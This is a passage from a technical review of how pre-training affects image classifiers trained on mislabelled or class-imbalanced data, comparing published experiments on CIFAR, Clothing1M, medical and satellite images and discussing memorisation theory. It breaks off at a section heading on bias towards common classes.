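The experiment's baseline is weak. Ten epochs is very little training from random weights, and 83.3% is low for clean CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues report 96.0% for a larger network trained normally. Szczecina and colleagues chose 10 epochs because overfitting on the clean data began around then. But the SimCLR networks had already trained for 100 epochs on the same images, so part of their lead, including the 5 points on clean labels, may come from extra training.

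To check whether more supervised training would remove the benefit of SimCLR pre-training, the team extended supervised training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong. The network trained from scratch took longer to reach its peak accuracy, then lost accuracy quickly as it fitted the errors. A network with 25 epochs of SimCLR pre-training reached a higher peak and declined more slowly, so the benefit remained. The check covered one dataset and one corruption rate, and it did not include ImageNet weights.

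### Human and web errors

Symmetric corruption is the easiest to produce but not the most realistic. Szczecina and colleagues also used the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for the CIFAR images, this time with 50 epochs of SimCLR.

| Dataset | Share of wrong labels | From scratch | SimCLR | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human labels | About 10% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 4.4 |
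| CIFAR-10, human labels | About 40% | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | About 40% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 3.7 |

SimCLR's gains with human errors are about the same size as its gains on clean labels, which were 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. They are smaller than its gains with 40% symmetric corruption, which were 9.8 and 9.0 points. The shorter pre-training may account for some of this difference, but Szczecina and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes within 50 epochs.

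The Cars results follow the same pattern, with a far smaller gap for web errors than for symmetric (random) ones. Together, these results suggest that pre-training's advantage grows steeply with random errors and much more slowly with the errors that people and search engines make. Most published results use random errors, so they probably exaggerate how much label errors in ordinary data increase that advantage.

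Szczecina and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on Clothing1M, whose shop labels contain many natural errors. SimCLR pre-training on the clothing images gave higher accuracy than starting from random or ImageNet weights, and 20 epochs of pre-training were enough to outperform ImageNet weights.

### Why do the 2019 and 2025 results differ?

Both teams found that ImageNet weights beat random ones on corrupted CIFAR-10, but the benefit differed in size. The 2025 accuracies can be roughly converted to areas under the error curve, for comparison with the earlier results, by assuming that error reaches 90% when the labels are completely random. This gives areas of about 38 from scratch, 30 with ImageNet weights and 25 with SimCLR. On this estimate, ImageNet pre-training reduces the area by 22%, about half the reduction that Hendrycks and colleagues measured.

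Differences in how the teams prepared and fine-tuned the ImageNet weights may explain much of this. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained on images the same size as CIFAR's. Szczecina and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with a first layer adapted to small images. Standard ImageNet weights are trained on much larger images and have a first layer of a different shape, so that layer probably had to start from random values. Szczecina and colleagues also used Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so a learning rate of 0.001 usually changes the weights much faster than the same rate did in the 2019 study. Fast changes driven by wrong labels could overwrite useful pre-trained features.

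*Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) provides evidence for this reading. Ghosh and Lan pre-trained a ResNet-50 either on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images or with SimCLR on the CIFAR images, then fine-tuned it for 120 epochs with plain cross-entropy. Their corruption procedure can redraw the true class, so at their stated rate of 90%, 81% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. This setting is the closest match to the 80% rate in the 2025 experiment.

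| Experiment | Labels actually wrong | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szczecina and colleagues | 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| Ghosh and Lan | 81% | 42.7% | 62.7% | 82.9% |

Ghosh and Lan took their from-scratch figure from an earlier paper that used a smaller network, so their first column is only a rough guide. Even so, ImageNet weights can clearly still help when four in five labels are wrong. The near-failure in 2025 seems to have resulted from that training recipe. The 120 epochs of fine-tuning also show that a pre-trained network can do well without the very short schedule of 2019. However, Ghosh and Lan kept 1,000 clean images for validation, which would help in choosing when to stop training.

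In both experiments, however, SimCLR beats ImageNet weights by more than 20 points at this level of corruption. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, Ghosh and Lan's ResNet-50 did better with ImageNet weights (81.5%) than with SimCLR (75.4%). SimCLR led 72.0% to 70.3% at a stated corruption rate of 20%, and 52.1% to 38.9% at 90%.

ImageNet pre-training's advantage on CIFAR with clean labels probably comes in part from the many classes the two datasets share. ImageNet contains only two of Clothing1M's 14 classes. On Clothing1M, Ghosh and Lan reached 73.3% accuracy with SimCLR, while another team had reported 68.9% with ImageNet weights and the same loss.

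### Medical and satellite images

Medical labels often come from non-specialists or from software that reads doctors' reports, so wrong labels are a practical concern. *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) reports better accuracy and less memorisation on X-ray and tissue images after self-supervised pre-training. Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) extended this to eight pre-training methods and five datasets, including ultrasound scans and photographs of skin, in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset's own images and tested symmetric corruption rates from 50% to 80%. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR, helped most. Both studies used correction methods in the supervised stage, so the results do not show how much pre-training would add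 to training without them.

A newer or larger pre-trained model is not always safer. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, fine-tuned the same vision transformer from three sets of pre-trained weights, using 15,000 chest X-rays. They measured the chance that the network would score a random image with a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, higher than a random image without it. Guessing would give 50%.

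| Starting weights | Clean labels | 40% symmetric corruption | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 90.3% | 77.9% | 12.4 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | 80.3% | 8.7 |
| Supervised ImageNet | 86.4% | 80.7% | 5.6 |

DINOv3 went from first place to last. For one finding, partial lung collapse, its score dropped by 33.9 points, while the score for ImageNet weights dropped by 1.2. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test images, which does not measure how much results would vary between training runs, so the exact ranking at 40% is uncertain. They did not train a network from scratch, so the experiment shows that pre-trained weights differ in their resistance to wrong labels, but not whether any of them beats random weights.

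Two experiments on satellite and aerial images do include networks that start from random weights, and their results appear to disagree. Szczecina and colleagues trained a small vision transformer for 10 epochs on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by land use. When 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.2% for the network trained from scratch and from 96.8% to 92.9% for the one that started from DINOv2 weights. With the best of seven self-supervised methods for pre-training on the EuroSAT images themselves, it fell only from 97.6% to 96.2%. Pre-training therefore raised accuracy and also reduced the drop caused by wrong labels.

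Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses from random weights in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*. Their task was segmentation, and the label errors they introduced imitated real faults in maps: shifted labels, coarse labels, loose outlines and missing objects. They adjusted each type until the corrupted maps overlapped the correct ones by about 0.70 on average. The scores below are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. All three rows for each dataset use the same large vision transformer.

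| Dataset | Starting weights | Clean labels | Drop | With label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | Random | 69.0 | 8.5 | 60.5 |
| Burn scars | DINOv3, satellite images | 77.0 | 18.1 | 58.9 |
| Burn scars | DINOv3, web images | 81.8 | 13.8 | 68.0 |
| French land cover | Random | 27.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| French land cover | DINOv3, satellite images | 52.4 | 6.3 | 46.1 |
| French land cover | DINOv3, web images | 50.7 | 3.5 | 47.2 |

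Random weights had the smallest drop on both datasets, but on French land cover the resulting score was still little more than half that of either pre-trained network. When a network learns little from clean labels, its score has less room to fall when the labels get worse. Khanal and colleagues saw the same effect across datasets, where their skin photographs seemed the least sensitive to wrong labels, largely because accuracy on them was already low. A low starting score explains the burn-scar result less well, since random weights ended slightly ahead of DINOv3's satellite version, though well behind its web version.

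These two datasets had only 524 and 1,000 training images, and pre-training gave a large advantage on both even with clean labels. The nine networks that Saif and colleagues tested ranked almost the same with clean labels as with label errors, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. Clean accuracy was therefore a good guide to accuracy under label errors, unlike on Stanford Cars, where random and pre-trained weights tied on clean labels and differed only when the labels were wrong.

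## Why do pre-trained networks resist wrong labels?

Pre-trained networks can also memorise wrong labels, but when the errors are random, these networks usually reach a higher accuracy than randomly initialised ones before memorising them. There are three main explanations. Fine-tuning may need so little training that it ends before much memorisation happens. Staying close to good starting weights may prevent a network from fitting arbitrary labels. Pre-trained features may match the true classes so closely that random errors are hard to fit. All three explanations depend on how memorisation develops during training.

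### Patterns first, errors later

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image networks fitted completely random labels with the same training settings used for real labels. They also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly when only some labels were random, and test error approached 90%, the level expected from guessing, as the share of random labels approached 100%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is puzzling: if networks did well on new data because they could express only simple rules, they should have failed to fit random labels.

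In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that the order of learning matters. They trained a simple network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network classified many images correctly almost every time and many others incorrectly almost every time, which suggests that some images fit a shared pattern and others do not. With random labels, the images differed much less in difficulty.

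They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, and then fell. As it fell, many more images lay close to a boundary between classes, where a change too small for a person to notice would alter the prediction. Fitting the wrong labels required more complicated boundaries.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the wrongly labelled images, but it later switched to predicting their wrong labels.

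They also proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, provided the clusters are tight and there are nearly as many input dimensions as examples. A model can learn patterns first without depth or pre-training, so pre-training must change how much a network learns in the early phase or how long that phase lasts.

### A training run with 60% wrong labels

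A small calculation shows why accuracy rises and then falls. Suppose a ten-class training set contains 1,000 pictures of cats, and symmetric corruption has made 60% of the labels wrong. About 400 pictures are still labelled "cat", and each of the other nine labels appears on about 67.

With cross-entropy, each picture pushes the score for "cat" by an amount equal to its recorded label (1 for "cat", 0 for anything else) minus the predicted probability of "cat". An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. As it learns what cats have in common, the pushes change:

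| Predicted probability of "cat" | Push from 400 correct labels | Push from 600 wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 × 0.9 = +360 | 600 × −0.1 = −60 | +300 |
| 0.4 | 400 × 0.6 = +240 | 600 × −0.4 = −240 | 0 |

At first the correct labels have the most influence, although they are a minority, because the wrong labels are split between nine classes. The total push on the score for "dog" is about −33. The network therefore learns to call these pictures cats, and its accuracy on new pictures rises.

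The pushes cancel once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 and each other class about 0.07. It still correctly predicts "cat" every time, but its average loss has only fallen from 2.30 to 1.99. The features that all cats share cannot reduce the loss further. To lower it, the network has to link each recorded label to details that distinguish that picture from others, such as a patch of background. Those details mislead it on new pictures, so test accuracy falls while training accuracy keeps rising.

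The proof by Liu and colleagues describes the same shift. The gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink, those from wrongly labelled ones grow, and training eventually fits every wrong label. In a real network the two phases overlap.

Fine-tuned networks also go through both phases. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet on MIT-Indoor, a set of indoor scenes in 67 classes. Test accuracy rose and then fell at corruption rates of 60% and 80%. The same happened in the Mini-ImageNet experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where the pre-trained network peaked much higher than the one trained from scratch but also lost more accuracy afterwards.

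### Fewer and smaller updates

A pre-trained network already has features that help to separate cats from dogs. Fine-tuning mainly has to connect those features to the new labels, which takes few steps, whereas memorising thousands of unrelated errors takes many. If training stops in between, the network keeps most of the useful learning and avoids most of the harm from the wrong labels.

A low learning rate lengthens this window. In the linear case that Liu and colleagues analysed, the early phase lasts at least a constant divided by the learning rate, measured in steps, so cutting the rate to a tenth multiplies the guaranteed number of safe steps by ten. This gives some support to comparing the 2019 training schedules by epochs times learning rate.

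Slowing memorisation also helps networks that are not pre-trained. Arpit and colleagues compared several regularisers and found that dropout best limited the fit to random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones. This may be why tuned dropout closed part of the gap between pre-trained and randomly initialised networks on Stanford Cars.

Part of the advantage of pre-trained networks must come from what their starting weights contain, not just from shorter training, because they also had higher peak accuracy in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

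### Staying close to the starting weights

Suppose training runs without early stopping, but the weights can move only a short distance from their starting values. The network can then represent only some of the possible labellings of the training set. If the starting weights are good, one of those labellings will be close to the truth. A randomly initialised network can also stay near its starting weights, but it is unlikely to find a good classifier there.

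Li and Zhang turned this idea into a bound on test loss. Let layer i move a distance of at most Dᵢ from its pre-trained weights, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. With probability at least 1 − 2q over the choice of n training examples:

test loss ≤ training loss + a + M √[(A · S² · ΣDᵢ² + 3 ln(n/q) + 8) / n]

Here a is a small allowance that can take any positive value, and M is the largest possible loss. The other two terms are

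A = 36R²H log(4LHM) / a²

S = Σᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (Bⱼ + Dⱼ)

R is the largest size of an input, H is the width of the widest layer, and L is the number of layers. Bⱼ is an upper limit on how much pre-trained layer j can stretch a signal. In words, a network that fits its training data is more certain to do well on new data if its weights have moved less from their pre-trained values, or if it was trained on more examples.

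The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which compares two probability distributions over the network's weights. One is centred on the starting weights, which cannot depend on the target data, and the other on the final weights. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the penalty for the distance between their centres is distance² / 2σ². A larger σ reduces this penalty, but it also raises the loss sharply unless the network is robust to random changes in its weights. The bound is therefore tighter when the final weights are close to the starting weights and the network is robust to such changes.

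Memorising wrong labels always creates a gap between training and test performance. With 60% symmetric corruption and ten classes, no classifier can match more than 40% of the recorded labels on new images on average, because the label errors are unpredictable. A network that matches every recorded label in training therefore has a gap of at least 60 points. If a bound kept the gap below 10 points, the network could match at most 50% of its training labels.

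Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on seven datasets and found that the weights moved only a short distance relative to their original size, with the top layers moving furthest. They also tested how well networks tolerate changes to their weights by adding random noise to the final weights. On MIT-Indoor, increasing the noise a hundredfold raised the loss from 0.33 to 1.11 in the pre-trained network, and from 0.44 to 2.51 in the one trained from scratch.

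They also limited the distance directly, with tighter limits for the lower layers. Their full method combines these limits with steps that relabel suspicious images and give them less weight. An earlier, simpler method uses only a distance limit, which is the same for every layer. The table gives test accuracy on MIT-Indoor. Ordinary fine-tuning in the table includes early stopping.

| Method | 20% random errors | 40% | 60% | 80% | 25% image-dependent errors |
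|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0% | 57.5% | 44.6% | 27.1% | 67.5% |
| Distance limit only | 69.5% | 62.7% | 51.2% | 30.2% | 68.9% |
| Full method | 72.5% | 68.1% | 57.6% | 34.1% | 70.1% |

The clearest test is in the second row, where adding a distance limit to early stopping gained between 3 and 7 points when the label errors were random. The gain was only 1.4 points in the last column, where the wrong labels came from another network's predictions and so depended on the image.

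### Distance and curvature

The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) calculated that the bound is about 10²⁷ for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so a guarantee that large is useless in practice.

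The improved measure accounts for the direction in which the weights move. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A long move in a flat direction can therefore add less to the measure than a short move in a sharply curved one. Suppose a network has two weights, with curvature 0.01 along the first and 4 along the second. Moving the first weight by 3 adds 3² × 0.01 = 0.09, while moving the second by 1 adds 1² × 4 = 4.

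For each layer, let vᵢ be the list of changes in the weights and Hᵢ⁺ the Hessian with its negative curvatures set to zero. Let hᵢ be the largest value of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ over all the data. With probability at least 0.99:

test loss ≤ (1 + a) × training loss + (1 + a) √M · Σ√hᵢ / √n + a small remainder

The remainder shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/4). The calculated penalty was 2.26 for CIFAR-10 and 7.23 for CIFAR-100. This is a huge improvement, but assigning every class equal probability would give losses of 2.30 and 4.61, so the bound still guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. The calculation also used the largest curvature over both the training and test images. The bound is mainly useful for comparing networks, since it rose and fell with the actual gap between training and test loss across seven fine-tuning methods.

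Ju and colleagues extended the bound to wrong labels by reweighting the loss with the inverse of the corruption matrix. On average, the reweighted loss equals the loss on the true labels, but the penalty is larger. For ten classes and symmetric corruption, their formula multiplies the penalty by about 2.1 at a corruption rate of 60% and 3.9 at 80%.

Their method combines this loss with distance limits. On a set of sketches with 60% random errors, a ResNet-18 reached 70.0%, against 53.8% for fine-tuning with early stopping. A second experiment separated the two components, using six sets of images that simple programs had labelled, with error rates from 35% to 63%. Averaging the published results over the six sets gives:

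| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | 61.2% |
| Reweighted loss only | 65.2% |
| Distance limits only | 68.1% |
| Both | 68.8% |

Distance limits alone produced most of the gain, even though these errors were not random flips. This is good evidence that staying near pre-trained weights protects a network. It is less direct evidence for why pre-trained and randomly initialised networks differ, because every network in the comparison was pre-trained. Ju and colleagues note that their bound also holds for random starting weights, with distance measured from those weights. The theory also assumes that the activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) have smooth derivatives. The standard ResNet activation has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the networks they tested.

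### Features with few strong directions

Distance limits do not explain what makes a starting point good. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, explain this for contrastive pre-training, such as SimCLR. They freeze the pre-trained features and train only a linear head on the corrupted labels.

The theory divides each class into sub-classes, as "fruit" might contain apples and oranges. It links two altered images if the same original could have produced both, and gives the link a weight equal to the probability of that happening. It then makes two assumptions:

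- Within a sub-class, links are about equally strong. The ratio between the weights of two links from the same image lies between 1/(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, for a small δ.
- Links between different sub-classes are weak, at most ξ times as strong as links within one, for a small ξ.

The features of the n training images form a table with one row per image. Singular value decomposition splits this table into directions, each of which assigns one number to every image and has a strength called its singular value. In the ideal case, one strong direction assigns the same value to every apple image and zero to all other images.

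Xue and colleagues prove that, with k sub-classes, the feature table has k large singular values, and the rest sum to at most a constant times √δ + ξ. Such a table is usually called "nearly low-rank", since a few directions account for almost all of it. The k strong directions also line up with the true labels.

The linear head minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, with strength β. For each singular direction, its prediction keeps a share λ/(λ + β) of the part of the labels along that direction, where λ is the square of the singular value. With β = 0.1, the prediction keeps 91% of the part along a direction with λ = 1, but only 1% along one with λ = 0.001. The head therefore learns the parts of the labels along directions with large λ and ignores most of the rest.

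To see the effect on errors, the theory first adds independent Gaussian noise to the labels, with an average squared size of σ² per image. The expected squared error, measured against the true labels, is then at most the sum of two terms:

bias² = (β/(1 + β))² + O(δ + ξ)

variance = σ² (k/n) / (1 + β)² + σ² O((√δ + ξ)/β)

O(x) means at most a constant times x. Bias is the error that would remain without noise, either because the penalty shrinks the predictions or because the features do not match the classes. Variance is the noise that the head fits.

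In an example with 50,000 images, 10 strong directions, and δ and ξ equal to zero, the labels of one class form a list of 50,000 numbers, and the true labels lie entirely within the ten strong directions. Random noise has no preferred direction, so those ten hold on average 10/50,000, or 0.02%, of its squared size. With β = 0.1, the head keeps 91% of the true labels and, on average, less than 0.02% of the squared size of the noise. If all 50,000 directions were equally strong, it would keep 91% of both the true labels and the noise.

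Averaging protects against wrong labels much as it does against Gaussian noise. If 5,000 cats share one strong direction and 60% of their labels are wrong, about 2,000 are labelled "cat" and about 333 are given each of the other labels. The head can only give all the cats the same answer, so it chooses "cat", by far the most common label. Chance would typically change each count of 333 by about 18, far too little for another label to overtake "cat".

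For symmetric corruption with sub-classes of equal size, the theorem guarantees the right answer on every training image up to a corruption rate of (K − 1)/K, minus a term that depends on δ, where K is the number of classes. Ignoring that term, the limit for ten classes is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common. For pair corruption the limit is 50%. If the largest sub-class is ten times the size of the smallest, the 90% limit falls to 47%.

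These results concern the training images, but Xue and colleagues found in experiments that accuracy on the true training labels closely follows test accuracy, especially when many labels are wrong. The results also assume that pre-training fully minimises a particular contrastive loss, whereas real training only approaches the minimum. The theorem does not cover supervised ImageNet pre-training, which the 2019 experiment used.

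### What changes when every weight can move

Most of the experiments on wrong labels used full fine-tuning, which the theorem does not cover, so Xue and colleagues looked at the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Early in training, it has roughly the same role as the feature table has for a linear head. They compared the Jacobians of a SimCLR network and a randomly initialised one on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

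Pre-training made the weaker directions much weaker, so the network should fit random errors more slowly. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes the same principle in deep linear networks, which learn strong directions first and fit noise late. With 80% of labels flipped, the randomly initialised network began to fit the wrong labels within a few epochs, while the pre-trained one took much longer.

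The other part of the explanation, alignment with the true classes, hardly applies here. The ten strongest directions accounted for 10.1% of the squared size of the true labels with pre-training and 10.0% without it. A single direction that gave every class and every image the same value would account for 10%. For full fine-tuning, slower memorisation is therefore a much better supported explanation than features that already match the classes.

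Xue and colleagues therefore claim only an early advantage. Fine-tuning all the weights usually gave higher test accuracy than training the head alone, but it eventually overfitted, especially when most labels were wrong. This suggests that much of the memorisation happens in the feature extractor, though this is unsettled. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites evidence that memorisation happens in the last layers, evidence that it happens in neurons scattered across the network, and evidence that the classifier itself is not responsible.

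Some of the benefit of pre-training may not depend on classes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pre-training on random labels, which contain no information about classes, can help a network learn real labels on new images, although it can also do harm. The proposed reason for the benefit is that the weights adapt to the main directions in which the images vary.

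### When the errors have patterns of their own

All three explanations work best if errors are random. Jiang and colleagues tested whether networks still learn patterns first when errors come from web searches. They used the fall from peak to final accuracy as the sign of an early phase of useful learning followed by memorisation. At a corruption rate of 60%, the falls were:

| Dataset | Starting weights | Symmetric errors (points) | Web errors (points) |
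|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Random | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet | Pre-trained | 39.6 | 8.3 |
| Stanford Cars | Random | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Stanford Cars | Pre-trained | 14.7 | 1.8 |

They conclude that networks may not learn patterns first when the errors come from the web, at least for closely related classes such as car models, and that early stopping may then achieve little. The small falls are clear, but they could have other causes. Fitting a web error may do less harm because the wrong image often resembles the right ones. Small falls are also not specific to web errors, since training from scratch on Cars produced only small falls with symmetric errors too, including one of 3.2 points at a corruption rate of 40%.

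Errors that follow a pattern also break an assumption behind the theories. The noisy-label bound of Ju and colleagues and the symmetric case of Xue and colleagues both assume that every image in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a Honda Civic, which is easier to mistake for a Honda Accord from the side than from the front. Suppose 60% of the side views of Civics are labelled "Accord". Good features may well group those side views together, and most of that group would have the wrong label. A linear head on such features would learn "Accord" as a pattern early in training, with little change to the weights.

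## Does pre-training help when some classes are rare?

Rare classes have few images, and training also biases the network towards common classes. Take the earlier example of 1,000 cats, 100 dogs and 10 trucks, all correctly labelled. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about one third. The cross-entropy gradients from the truck images push the "truck" score up by a total of 10 × 2/3, or about 7, while those from the cat and dog images push it down by 1,100 × 1/3, or about 367. Until the network learns features that distinguish trucks, its loss is lowest when it gives every image a 0.9% chance of being a truck.

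*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports this pattern in real training runs. Early in training, the networks classified nearly everything as the majority class, and accuracy on the minority class fell to zero before rising again.

Pre-training could help with the shortage of images in rare classes, because a network that already has useful features needs fewer images of trucks to learn to recognise them. It would less obviously reduce the bias towards common classes, because the target data have the same class proportions whatever the starting weights.

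### The 2019 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 until its classes ranged from 5,000 images down to 250, and did the same to CIFAR-100 with limits of 500 and 25. A parameter γ controlled how quickly class sizes fell between the two limits, and they tried seven values from 0.2 to 2.0. They compared a Wide ResNet trained from scratch with one pre-trained on the shrunken ImageNet images and then fully fine-tuned.

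The table shows the average test error over all classes, then over minority classes, which are those smaller than the average class. The middle column gives the best of three re-balancing methods, all starting from random weights. One repeats images of rare classes, one creates new images by blending similar ones from the same rare class, and one gives rare classes more weight in the loss.

| Dataset | γ | From scratch | From scratch, best re-balancing | Pre-trained |
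|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 23.7% / 26.0% | 19.7% / 21.7% | 8.0% / 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 20.0% / 24.5% | 18.1% / 22.1% | 7.4% / 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 15.8% / 20.2% | 15.3% / 19.8% | 7.2% / 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 69.7% / 72.0% | 57.4% / 61.0% | 37.8% / 41.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 57.2% / 64.4% | 51.3% / 58.4% | 34.9% / 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 47.0% / 57.1% | 45.8% / 56.3% | 33.5% / 42.2% |

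Pre-training cut the total error by more than half at every setting on CIFAR-10, and by 29% to 46% on CIFAR-100. No re-balancing method reduced it nearly as much. As in the label-corruption experiment, the team repeated the pre-training without the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10. This raised the total error by only 2.1 points, so most of the gain remained.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that much of the gain comes from the minority classes. To check this, one needs to know how many classes count as minority, which depends on the class sizes. The published formula for the size of class c is

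n_c = a / (b + (c − 1)^(−γ))

where a and b set the largest and smallest sizes. Taken literally, it gives the first class no images, because zero to a negative power is infinite. The minus sign is probably a slip. Without it, the first class is the largest and the last is the smallest, which matches the description in the text. For CIFAR-10 the formula then becomes

n_c = 5,000 / (1 + 19 × ((c − 1)/9)^γ)

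At γ = 2.0, the class sizes are about 5,000, 4,050, 2,580, 1,607 and so on down to 250, and seven of the ten classes are smaller than average. The published errors imply an error on the three largest classes of about 5.5% when training from scratch and 2.1% with pre-training. Pre-training reduced error on the minority classes by more percentage points, 10.8 against 3.4, but those classes had a higher error to begin with. Proportionally, their error fell by 53%, while the error on the three largest classes fell by about 60%.

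Pre-training made the network better at every kind of class, but rare classes remained about as much harder than average as they were without it. At γ = 2.0, the ratio of minority error to total error on CIFAR-10 is 1.28 from scratch and 1.31 with pre-training, and on CIFAR-100 it is 1.21 and 1.26. At γ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, nine of the ten classes count as minority, so the two errors can hardly differ.

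### Rare classes or a small training set?

Removing images from some classes also shrinks the whole training set. By the corrected formula, CIFAR-10 falls from 50,000 images to about 7,600 at γ = 0.2, 10,400 at 1.0 and 16,500 at 2.0. CIFAR-100 falls to between about 3,500 and 15,500. Hendrycks and colleagues did not train on balanced sets of the same sizes, so their experiment does not separate the gain due to imbalance from the gain due to having fewer images. Kaiming He and colleagues had already found on COCO that pre-training helps when images are scarce.

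The amount of data has a large effect on error even when the class ratio is fixed. In *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, Yang and Xu kept the largest class of CIFAR-10 at 50 times the size of the smallest and varied only the amount of data. A ResNet-32 trained from scratch had an error of 25.2% on the full set, 28.7% on three-quarters of it and 33.4% on half. This range of about 8 points is roughly as wide as the range across all seven settings in the 2019 experiment.

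The networks trained from scratch may also have been trained too briefly. At γ = 0.2 an epoch had only 7,600 images, so their 100 epochs covered 760,000 images, against 5 million for the full CIFAR-10. Longer training helped a lot on COCO, and it might have narrowed the gap here too, especially as there were no wrong labels to memorise. It probably would not have closed the gap. Repeating images until every class has 5,000 raises the total to 5 million, if the copies count towards each epoch, and this method still had an error of 21.0%.

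### Self-supervised pre-training on the imbalanced images

Yang and Xu also tested pre-training without outside images. They first trained a network on the imbalanced images without their labels, then trained it on the same images with labels. On the small CIFAR images, the first stage was rotation prediction, in which the network predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On the larger datasets, it was MoCo, which compares altered copies of images. All the test sets are balanced.

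| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Error from scratch | Error after self-supervised pre-training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25.2% | 21.8% | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 56.2% | 55.0% | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 61.6% | 54.4% | 7.2 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 500 | 39.3% | 35.6% | 3.7 |

These gains are much smaller than the 2019 gains from ImageNet weights, but they cannot come from extra images of the rare classes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-LT, the tail classes improved most, while the head classes stayed the same or improved slightly. Networks trained from scratch often mistook tail images for head classes, and pre-training made this less common.

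Yang and Xu report that the benefit of pre-training grows with the imbalance. With a loss that gives rare classes more weight, pre-training lowered the CIFAR-10 error by 4.2 points at an imbalance ratio of 100 and by 1.7 points at a ratio of 10. But the more imbalanced set was also smaller, with 12,406 images against 20,431, and its error without pre-training was higher. The relative reductions in error were nearly the same, at 15% and 13%. On CIFAR-100 the trend is clearer, with relative reductions of 7% and 2%.

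The pre-trained networks also had more training in total, because their labelled stage was as long as that of the randomly initialised networks. The extra training may matter most on ImageNet-LT, where pre-training helped a ResNet-50 by 7.2 points but a much smaller ResNet-10 by only 1.1. The gain also depended on the pre-training method. On CIFAR-10, pre-training with MoCo added only 1 point, and Yang and Xu suspect that MoCo needs more images to work well.

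They support the experiments with a simple theoretical case. Two classes of points in d dimensions share the same centre, but the common class is more spread out, with β times the variance of the rare one. The rare class is like a ball inside a wider cloud, so no flat boundary separates them well. Now suppose that self-supervised pre-training supplies a feature that measures squared distance from the centre. A classifier then only has to learn one number, the distance at which to switch from one class to the other. With N₊ rare and N₋ common examples, it finds a good threshold with probability at least

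1 − 2exp(−N₋dδ²/8) − 2exp(−N₊dδ²/8)

where δ is a tolerance, and a smaller δ gives a stronger guarantee about the error. With d = 1,000, β = 4, δ = 0.1 and only ten rare examples, the chance of failure is below 0.001%, and so is the guaranteed error.

This shows how a good feature can make up for a shortage of rare examples, but it assumes that pre-training finds exactly the right feature, which is the hard part. The case against raw data is also weaker than it looks. Yang and Xu prove that a linear classifier on the raw data is wrong at least 25% of the time, but their proof excludes classifiers that favour the common class. A classifier that always chose the common class could have a very low overall error, though its macro accuracy would be 50%.

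### Does pre-training remove the bias towards common classes?

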